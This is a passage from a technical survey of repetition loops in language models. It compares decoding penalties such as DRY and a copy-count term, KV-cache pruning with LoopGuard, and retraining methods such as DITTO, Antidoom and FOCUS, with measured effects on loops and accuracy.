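In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) compared DRY with other penalties on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the share of steps at which the model extended a sequence of at least four tokens that had already occurred. DRY reduced this share from 12.4 to 6.5 per cent, while the multiplicative penalty reduced it to 8.3 per cent. Changing the same number of scores at random had almost no effect, which shows that DRY's effect depends on matching earlier text. N-gram blocking reduced the share further, to 4.3 per cent, but on Llama-3-70B it also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 92 to 81 per cent.

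These texts had at most 256 tokens, and the models generated them by plain sampling at temperature 1, which can't produce a lock. The comparison shows that DRY reduces copying, but it doesn't show that DRY ends an established loop under top-p.

### A limit built into DRY

DRY has to allow some repetition, such as the line breaks in a list or the names of speakers in a dialogue, so it treats newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks as sequence breakers. A match can't extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalises a breaker itself. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the breakers in a test of structured text, DRY penalised a necessary structural token at 28.4 per cent of steps, up from 1.2 per cent.

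The breakers also limit the penalty. Suppose that a loop unit has six tokens between one breaker and the next. When the model is about to write the sixth, only the five tokens before it can count as a match, however many copies the context contains. The largest possible penalty is therefore

0.8 × 1.75^(5 − 2) = 0.8 × 1.75³ = 4.29

This raises the log-odds threshold for a lock under top-p at 0.9 from 2.2 to 6.5 (a probability of about 0.998). Chen and Wang measured median log-odds above 6.5 after 200 copies in ten of eleven models. With eight tokens between breakers, the threshold is 15.3, which only two models exceeded.

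To test the limit, Chen and Wang took 40 sentences for each model, cut them to 24 tokens and inserted a colon at regular intervals. They counted how many of the loops that locked under top-p stayed locked when they added DRY:

| Tokens between colons | Still locked with DRY |
|---|---|
| 2 | 387 of 387 |
| 4 | 385 of 410 (94%) |
| 6 | 249 of 407 (61%) |
| 8 | 1 of 415 (0.2%) |
| 12 | 0 of 412 |

When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 loops. The extra punctuation itself was therefore not the cause.

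The same division appeared when six models wrote freely. With their default samplers, they produced 233 loops that had either no breaker or at least eight tokens between two breakers, and with DRY they produced none. Loops with shorter gaps between breakers fell only from 215 to 199. In some runs, loops with the shortest gaps became more common, so some texts that DRY kept out of one loop may have ended up in another. Models loop most in structured text, and JSON, tables and dialogue are full of breakers.

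### Counting the copies

Chen and Wang add a term that counts how often the same continuation has occurred. It looks for earlier places in the last 4,096 tokens where the same 24 tokens came before the candidate token, and it ignores breakers. If there are c such places, with c at least 2, the penalty is

0.8 × 3^(c − 2)

The penalty is 0.8 for two earlier places, 7.2 for four and 64.8 for six. The largest margin the researchers measured between a loop's token and the lock threshold was 37.6, counting only unseen tokens as alternatives, so six earlier places are enough to reopen any loop in their data. A frequency penalty of 0.5 would need about 75 copies to overcome the same margin if the token occurred once per copy.

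They used the count term both together with DRY's original penalty, where the larger of the two applies, and in place of it. Five models wrote 1,800 structured texts with each setting:

| Sampler | Texts with a loop | Loops that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY with the count term | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

Most loops that still appeared with the count term were short. In the combined version, they ended after a median of six copies on Qwen3-4B and five on Llama-3.1-8B.

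Some verbatim loops became near-copies. In Qwen3-4B, the share of texts that had no exact loop but in which more than half the lines nearly duplicated earlier ones rose from 8.9 per cent under DRY to 12.2 per cent with the count term added. The total share of repetitive texts still fell, from 21 to 14 per cent. Farid's heating controller did much worse, replacing nearly all exact loops with other repetition.

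Dropping DRY's breakers also removes the limit, and it left no detected loops in either model Chen and Wang tested. But the share of valid JSON fell from 31 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 27 to 11 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The count term avoids most of this damage because it acts only after a long sequence has recurred several times.

Counting patterns can also reduce repetition in other kinds of generator. In *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation*, Pachet (2026) used a Markov model trained on single pieces of music and added a penalty that grows with the number of times a short melodic pattern has occurred. In 4,096-note continuations of two works by Bach, the share of eight-note patterns that repeated an earlier one fell from 14.0 to 6.4 per cent, but the melodies followed the source slightly less closely.

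### When repetition is correct

Mathematical reasoning often requires a model to copy an expression exactly. DRY penalises even short matches, so it can cause copying errors. In one of Chen and Wang's examples, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

The table shows how accuracy changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH-500, a harder set from competitions:

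| Model and test | Default accuracy (%) | Change with DRY (points) | Change with count term alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0 | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4 | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2 | −11.4 | −1.0 |

The changes with the count term alone are small enough to be due to chance. Combining the count term with DRY didn't restore the lost accuracy, so the loss comes from DRY's penalty on the length of a match.

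Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss on Llama-3-70B, which scored 92.1 per cent on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0 with it. They searched only the last 1,024 tokens for matches, whereas Chen and Wang searched 4,096. But when Chen and Wang used the shorter range, Qwen3-4B was still 9.2 points below its default accuracy on MATH-500. The larger model and the easier problems probably account for much of the difference. Weidmann and colleagues' advice to leave DRY on by default in general chat therefore seems too broad, at least for small models solving mathematical problems.

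DRY also interferes with repetition that the user has requested. On 12 copying tasks, it reduced the success rate of two models from more than 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. On a stricter set of 16 tasks with 160 attempts per model, the count term alone recovered about half of the loss:

| Model | Default | DRY | Count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 126 | 29 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 120 | 17 | 62 |

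In another group of tasks, each record in a table or file had to contain the same note of more than 25 tokens. Both models scored zero with DRY. They inserted extra spaces into later copies, which broke the match and avoided the penalty but made the records wrong.

With the count term alone, four of the five models produced a share of the different items requested that was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller than with DRY. The term would also have penalised at least one continuation in 38 per cent of Qwen3-4B's loop-free structured texts, although at only 3 per cent of all positions. Chen and Wang recommend the combined version for lists of different items and the count term alone for reasoning and copying.

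### Removing copies from the context

Penalties counteract the copies' effect on the next token but leave the copies in place. A program can instead remove the copies from the KV cache, which stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that the attention heads can use them without recalculating. After the program deletes a token's entry, the model can no longer attend to that token, although the token stays in the output.

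*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to break loops. The program monitors the last 256 tokens for three signs: few different tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of predictions with a probability above 0.9. It acts if at least two signs are present and a further check confirms that the repetition persists.

The program then rebuilds the cache from the first 32 tokens of the context (which usually contain instructions), an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some of the recent text without the repeated blocks. If the loop soon returns, the program keeps even less of the recent text.

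The researchers tested LoopGuard on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2-1B with prompts designed to cause loops. One set asked for strict JSON based on long, noisy documents, and the other asked the model to repeatedly draft, correct and expand a text. Both models used greedy decoding with a limit of 2,500 tokens. With the full cache, 93.5 to 100 per cent of the texts looped, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 per cent with LoopGuard. The sampler and the model stayed the same, so this is strong evidence for Farid's view that the context keeps the model in the loop.

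Which tokens the program deletes also matters. H2O saves memory by keeping only the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are often the copies. On the drafting prompts, Qwen3-1.7B looped in 99.8 per cent of its texts with H2O, compared with 93.5 per cent with the full cache. StreamingLLM, which keeps the first tokens and the most recent ones, also failed to prevent loops, because the most recent tokens in a loop are all repeats.

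Timing made a large difference too. When the researchers pruned the cache regularly without waiting for a loop, 79.8 per cent of texts still looped, despite an average of 12.5 interventions per text. When the model's confidence was the only trigger, 35.4 per cent looped. With the full version, 1.3 per cent looped, with an average of 4.8 interventions per text. Even this version usually had to act several times, so removing the copies once often wasn't enough to keep the model out of a loop.

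The loop rates don't measure answer quality. A text counted as a loop only if it had at least 2,480 tokens, so a model that stopped early with a wrong answer would have counted as a success. LoopGuard's texts averaged about 1,300 to 1,500 tokens and had a much more varied vocabulary, but the researchers don't report how many JSON outputs were correct.

In a check for side effects, LoopGuard scored 53.6 out of 100 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents, compared with 50.5 for the full cache. But the answers are usually only a few words long, and LoopGuard doesn't act during the first 64 tokens of an answer. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much useful information a model loses when LoopGuard prunes its cache in the middle of a long text.

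### Deleting, summarising and restarting

Deleting text helps only if generation then continues differently. Under greedy decoding, restarting from the point just before a loop would produce the same loop again. Rollback avoids this by forbidding the loop's first token, and LoopGuard by leaving a context that the model has not processed before.

Without such a change, deletion can make matters worse, as it did when Gumaan's software removed the record of failed actions. Deletion helped in the running-total task by Sinha and colleagues, where each turn brought a new word, so removing the old answers didn't return the model to a state in which it had already failed. An agent that repeats itself because its history is full of the same action might also benefit from deletion, if it keeps the information it needs from that history.

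A summary could keep this information while removing the repeated wording, but it can also preserve the pattern. Recording that an agent has spent 50 turns trying to open a door may make another attempt more likely. Google's Pokémon-playing agent repeated itself despite regular summaries, but there was no comparable run without them to show whether they reduced the problem.

Starting again with an empty context removes every copy of the pattern, along with any useful work. It should help if an accident early in the text caused the pattern, but not if the model tends to reach the same pattern from any opening. Kaplanski's experiments suggest a less drastic option: inserting a long passage on another subject and keeping it in the context. For agents, tool replies already add new text at every step. Farid points out that such a reply could either break a loop or become part of it, and leaves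 open which happens more often.

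## Changing the model so that loops do not take hold

Samplers and penalties leave the model's own probabilities unchanged, so they have to counteract its tendency to loop in every text. Further training can change those probabilities and make the model less likely to enter a loop or to stay in one. In the bound by Lee and colleagues, the entry risk counts once but persistence counts at every step, so even a small drop in persistence can greatly lower the risk of a long loop.

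The main methods differ in whether they target entry into a loop, its persistence, or both. DITTO trains a model on text that is already repeating, so it mainly lowers persistence. Antidoom retrains the model at the token that begins the first repeat, so it mainly lowers entry. FOCUS and RePAIR, two methods for pruned models, are designed to lower both. Unlikelihood training, an older approach, penalises repeated words wherever they occur.

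### Penalising words that have already appeared

Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the right next token but never singles out a wrong one. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed this objective for repetition and added a second term:

loss = −ln p(right token) − α × Σ ln(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over every token c that occurred earlier in the text, except the correct next token, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α is 1, an earlier token with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3.

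They report, as evidence against the usual objective, that a model's top prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words at 62 per cent of positions, while the actual next word did so at 49 per cent. But the top prediction is a poor test of the model's probabilities, as in Guan and Huang's similar comparison.

In a simple case, the effect of the new term is easy to calculate. Suppose that only one earlier token is subject to the penalty, and that it really comes next with probability q. The average loss is then smallest when the model gives it a probability p such that

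p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] / (1 + α)

With α at 1, the penalty halves the token's odds. A token that should have a probability of 50 per cent gets 33 per cent, but one that should have 99.9 per cent still gets 99.8. Halving the odds subtracts only 0.69 from the log-odds, which Chen and Wang measured at between about 6 and 18 after 200 copies. Xu and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated sentence still rose from copy to copy in models trained with the penalty.

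Welleck and colleagues also added a training stage in which the model writes 100 tokens with greedy decoding and the loss penalises every token that belongs to a repeated sequence. In greedy texts from a model trained on Wikitext-103, the first method reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44 to 28 per cent, and 1,500 updates that included the second method reduced it to 6 per cent. The share in human text was 0.6 per cent. When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the retrained model's text to the original's in 82 per cent of comparisons.

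### Making each copy less likely than the last

Xu and colleagues designed DITTO to reverse self-reinforcement directly. They pick a sentence from the training text, keep the passage before it, and repeat the sentence until the model's input is full. For each token, the loss compares the probability in one copy, pₙ, with the probability of the same token in the copy before:

loss = −ln(1 − |pₙ − λ × pₙ₋₁|)

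The loss is smallest when pₙ equals λ times pₙ₋₁. With λ at 0.5, each token should become half as likely with every copy, so a token that starts with a probability of 0.8 should fall to 0.4, then 0.2, and below 0.001 after ten repeats. Half of the updates use this loss, and the other half train on ordinary text.

After this training, the probability of a repeated sentence fell quickly as the number of copies grew. The table shows results for greedy continuations on Wikitext-103. ScaleGrad is a method that favours words new to the text, and MAUVE measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

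| Training | Repeated four-word sequences (%) | Repeated sentences (%) | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2 | 14.5 | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, first method | 28.3 | 7.4 | 27.0 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, both methods | 7.6 | 0.05 | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0 | 5.2 | 25.8 | 0.74 |
| DITTO | 22.0 | 2.9 | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1 | 0.01 | – | – |

Unlikelihood training with both methods removed the most repetition, but Xu and colleagues found that the resulting texts often had little to do with the opening. DITTO left far more short repeats, yet its texts were the closest to human writing. It also lowered perplexity, although some of that improvement may come from the extra training on ordinary text.

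DITTO made less difference on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries. With a milder λ of 0.9, it raised the ROUGE-1 score, which measures a summary's word overlap with a human-written one, from 44.11 to 44.41. The software already blocked repeated three-word sequences in these summaries, so few verbatim loops remained for DITTO to prevent.

### Retraining the token where a loop begins

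Developers can also deal with loops during a chat model's normal training. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes how the company did this for a small reasoning model. It generated six answers to each prompt and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. If any of the six looped, the company used a looping answer as the rejected one, however good the rest of it was. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it penalised repeated sequences.

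The loop rate was 15.7 per cent before these stages and 15.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. It fell to 4.3 per cent after DPO and to 0.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. These figures don't separate the effect of the repetition penalty from that of rewarding correct answers.

Antidoom, which the company released in July 2026, is more selective. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* sets out the procedure:

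1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at a low temperature.
2. A program looks for a passage that occurs at least four times and covers at least 60 characters, and marks the first token of the first repeat.
3. The program collects up to 20 of the model's own most probable alternatives at that position.
4. Training makes the alternatives more likely than the marked token, at that position only.

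In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B model, "the" was the marked token in 11.4 per cent of about 20,000 cases, "So" in 4.5 per cent, "Alternatively" in 3.2 per cent and "Wait" in 2.6 per cent. The company thinks such words are overtrained and that the model falls back on them when it is uncertain. But "the" is common in all kinds of text, and the list doesn't show how often each word occurs outside loops. Before training, Liquid AI reduces the share of cases with the most frequent words, because suppressing those words too strongly damages reasoning.

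The training method comes from *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), which used it to remove overused phrases from stories. If Δ is the alternative's logit minus the marked token's logit, the loss for that alternative is

ln(1 + exp(m − Δ))

where m is the lead that the alternative should reach. With m at 2, an alternative that is 3 behind has a loss of 5.0, and one that is level has a loss of 2.1. A weight reduces the pressure as the alternative pulls ahead and removes it once the lead reaches m. Two further terms limit side effects. The marked token and its alternatives can move some distance from their original logits without a penalty, while the loss penalises any change in the rest of the vocabulary.

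In *Antislop*, this method removed 83 per cent of the targeted phrases from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with a list of 8,000 patterns. The model's writing-quality score fell only from 67.8 to 67.5. DPO removed 81 per cent of the phrases but lowered the score to 54.6. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was more prone to becoming repetitive under preference training, so the researchers changed only its output layer and removed 66 per cent of the phrases.

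Antidoom reduced the rate of loops from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent in the early LFM2.5-2.6B model, and from 22.9 to 1 per cent in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Test scores rose in both models. After training, both did best at low temperatures. Liquid AI therefore suggests that high temperatures had seemed to help reasoning models mainly because they prevented loops.

Liquid AI typically stops training when the alternatives win in only 35 per cent of the examples. Longer training tended to damage the model and create new loops. Loops become rare even though the marked token still wins in most examples, possibly because every further copy starts with the same token, which gives the model another chance to produce a different one. The training may also have lowered persistence, which Liquid AI didn't measure.

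In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, researchers at EdgeRunner AI repeated the Antidoom procedure. On 400 new prompts, Liquid AI's detector found loops in 181 of the original Qwen3.5-4B's outputs and in none after Antidoom. Scores on seven other tests held up. When the researchers didn't stop training early, 26 outputs looped and six of the seven scores fell sharply. On Gemma 4 E4B, the procedure yielded 2,080 training examples instead of 20,000, and 18 of 96 outputs looped both before and after training.

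Removing the loops often didn't produce a finished answer. Of the 181 prompts that had caused loops, 68 produced outputs that ended on their own after Antidoom, and the other 113 still ran to the token limit. Some of those 113 may only have needed more tokens, but a loop rate of zero overstates how many answers Antidoom fixed.

### Repairing a pruned model

Developers usually train a pruned model to match the original's probabilities, which is a form of distillation. Lee and colleagues argue that this can make loops worse. The pruned model has less capacity, so it may blur several good continuations together and give some probability to tokens that were implausible under the original. If top-p sampling keeps these tokens, they can lead into a loop. Elsewhere, the pruned model may concentrate its probability on one of several continuations that were almost equally likely under the original,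 which leaves fewer ways out of a loop.

FOCUS changes the target of distillation by weighting each token according to its probability q in the original model:

w = q^β + (1 − q)^γ

The weight is highest where the original model gives a token a probability near 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training on a new target, in which each original probability is multiplied by its weight and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. With β at 15, as in their tests, and γ at 1 for illustration, probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent become 40, 34 and 26 per cent, while a probability of 99 per cent falls only to 98.9. The method therefore keeps alternatives available where the original model spread its probability over several tokens, and it barely affects near-certain tokens.

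RePAIR uses pairs of continuations. When the pruned model falls into a loop, the program goes back to just before the first repeat and lets the unpruned model continue from there. The loss is

max(0, m + ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average values of −ln p per token in the good and the looping continuation. The loss reaches zero once the good one is better by the margin m. About 4,000 pairs worked almost as well as 12,000.

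Lee and colleagues removed a quarter of the width of Llama-3.1-8B and had it continue passages from Wikitext-103 with top-p at 0.9. They counted a text as degenerate if one repeated phrase made up at least 30 per cent of it:

| Training after pruning | Degenerate texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 7.30 | 21.69 |
| Distillation and unlikelihood | 5.37 | 21.67 |
| Distillation and DITTO | 5.27 | 22.07 |
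| Distillation and RePAIR | 2.23 | 22.05 |
| FOCUS | 1.73 | 22.32 |
| FOCUS and DITTO | 0.50 | 22.88 |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.57 | 23.12 |

The combinations with FOCUS made degenerate texts rare but raised perplexity by 5 to 7 per cent. Accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed about the same. An automated judge preferred FOCUS exactly as often as it preferred ordinary distillation, perhaps because most texts had no loop to begin with.

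To check whether loops persist, Lee and colleagues repeated sentences ten times in the context. The probability of the loop's next token rose more slowly with FOCUS, and adding RePAIR lowered it further. But they counted any other token as an exit from the loop, including tokens that top-p would discard, so the result shows weaker self-reinforcement, but the chance of leaving the loop under top-p may not have increased.

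### Editing a few neurons

The EdgeRunner researchers also tried to stop loops without training. Gemma 4 models often fail when a user asks for a long list of facts. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41.

To find neurons to edit, they recorded one looping output per model and switched off each layer in turn to see how the probability of the loop's next token changed. They then estimated how much each neuron in the candidate layers supported the loop by multiplying its activity by the sensitivity of that probability to the activity. Finally, they edited the top neurons and counted loops in complete outputs. They needed this count because the strongest signal in E2B came from layers 13 to 15, but the best edit was in layer 10.

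Silencing the three most loop-promoting neurons in that layer reduced E2B's loops from 13 to 4 in 128 outputs. Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output removed all 13. The researchers then tested the chosen edits on six other prompts, four of them rewordings of the originals, with new random seeds:

| Model and edit | Loops in the 128 outputs used for selection | Loops in 96 new outputs |
|---|---|---|
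| E2B, one neuron reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B, one neuron reversed and one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B, three neurons silenced | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B, three blocks of neurons silenced | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B, 1,062 neurons silenced | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

The single-neuron edit hardly worked on the new outputs. It stopped five loops but caused three new ones, and the number of outputs that ended by themselves fell from 90 to 81. The two-neuron edit did better on loops, but with it E2B covered only 70 per cent of the items in lists with a known length, down from 80. In the 26B model, the chosen edit was no better than random edits of the same size. The result for E4B is the most convincing, because the chosen edit beat all five random ones.

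The method doesn't seem to have found a general loop mechanism. When the researchers ranked E4B's neurons again using other looping outputs from the same prompt, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average). Editing 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B reduced loops from 181 to 104 in 400 outputs, but 34 of the 104 were new.

With longer limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger Gemma models often kept correcting themselves instead of looping verbatim. The 31B model kept returning to the title of one television episode, wrote that it was looping, and started the list again. The researchers suspect that the model hadn't learned the title, and an edit that reduces repetition can't supply missing information.

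### The cost to useful copying

A model also needs to repeat text when it quotes a source, reuses a variable name in code or follows the format of examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* gives the clearest measure of what happens when training stops rewarding repetition. The training loss for its billion-parameter models left out every token that simply continued an earlier pair of tokens, but did not penalise copying. The omission affected 31.7 per cent of the training text.

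After 5,000 steps, accuracy on repeated random strings was 13 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference. Perplexity at that stage was about 43, compared with 14 for the ordinary model, so copying accounts for a large part of an ordinary model's ability to predict text. Repetition dropout, Li and colleagues' method, also made prediction worse, but by less.

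By the end of training, the model was much worse at tasks where the answer is in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 14.5 to 5.4 per cent on questions about a given passage, and from 39 to 9 per cent on three classification tasks, where the right label often appears among the examples.

The model that copied less could still learn from examples in other ways. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital, its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. When no example contained the right answer, it did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1 per cent against 15.1 per cent. It also wrote more fluent text, because the ordinary model soon began repeating itself.

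The later methods change much less of a model than this, so they probably do less damage. But their published tests mostly cover reasoning, knowledge and general writing, not exact copying of long passages. DITTO may particularly impair a model's ability to repeat text on request. Xu and colleagues argue that training on ordinary text preserves useful repetition, since that text contains many recurring names and set phrases. But whole sentences almost never recur in it, so it would do little to teach the model to write the same sentence eight times when a user asks. Chen and Wang's copying tasks, which exposed this problem in DRY, would also be a good test for retrained models.

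### Whether the training treats the cause

There is a good case that training affects whether loops persist. In the artificial task by Pipis and colleagues, a tiny share of endlessly repetitive training text was enough to make loops last. DITTO trains a model to give a lower probability to continuing a repetition, but this makes its predictions worse for text that really is repetitive, such as a log or a chorus.

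If errors in learning cause the model to enter a loop, Antidoom could stop the loop without correcting those errors. In the same task, the model starts to loop because it can't tell which of five paths leads to the goal. Antidoom would make the five paths more likely than the jump back to the start, so the model would leave the loop, but it would still choose the right path only one time in five.

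Real models have often learned more than this, which would explain why their test scores rise. Liquid AI attributes the gains entirely to fewer loops and notes that the training data contain nothing new about mathematics or code. When the model lacks the next step or fact it needs, Antidoom can only replace the loop with another of the model's guesses. This is consistent with the 113 outputs that still ran to the limit and with Gemma's endless self-correction after the neuron edits.

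RePAIR comes closer to correcting the error because the good continuation comes from a more capable model. A similar method could help small reasoning models. For example, the OpenThinker student's teacher could often make progress from the text where the student got stuck. Training the student on these continuations would show it what to write where it fails, whereas Antidoom mainly teaches a model what to avoid.
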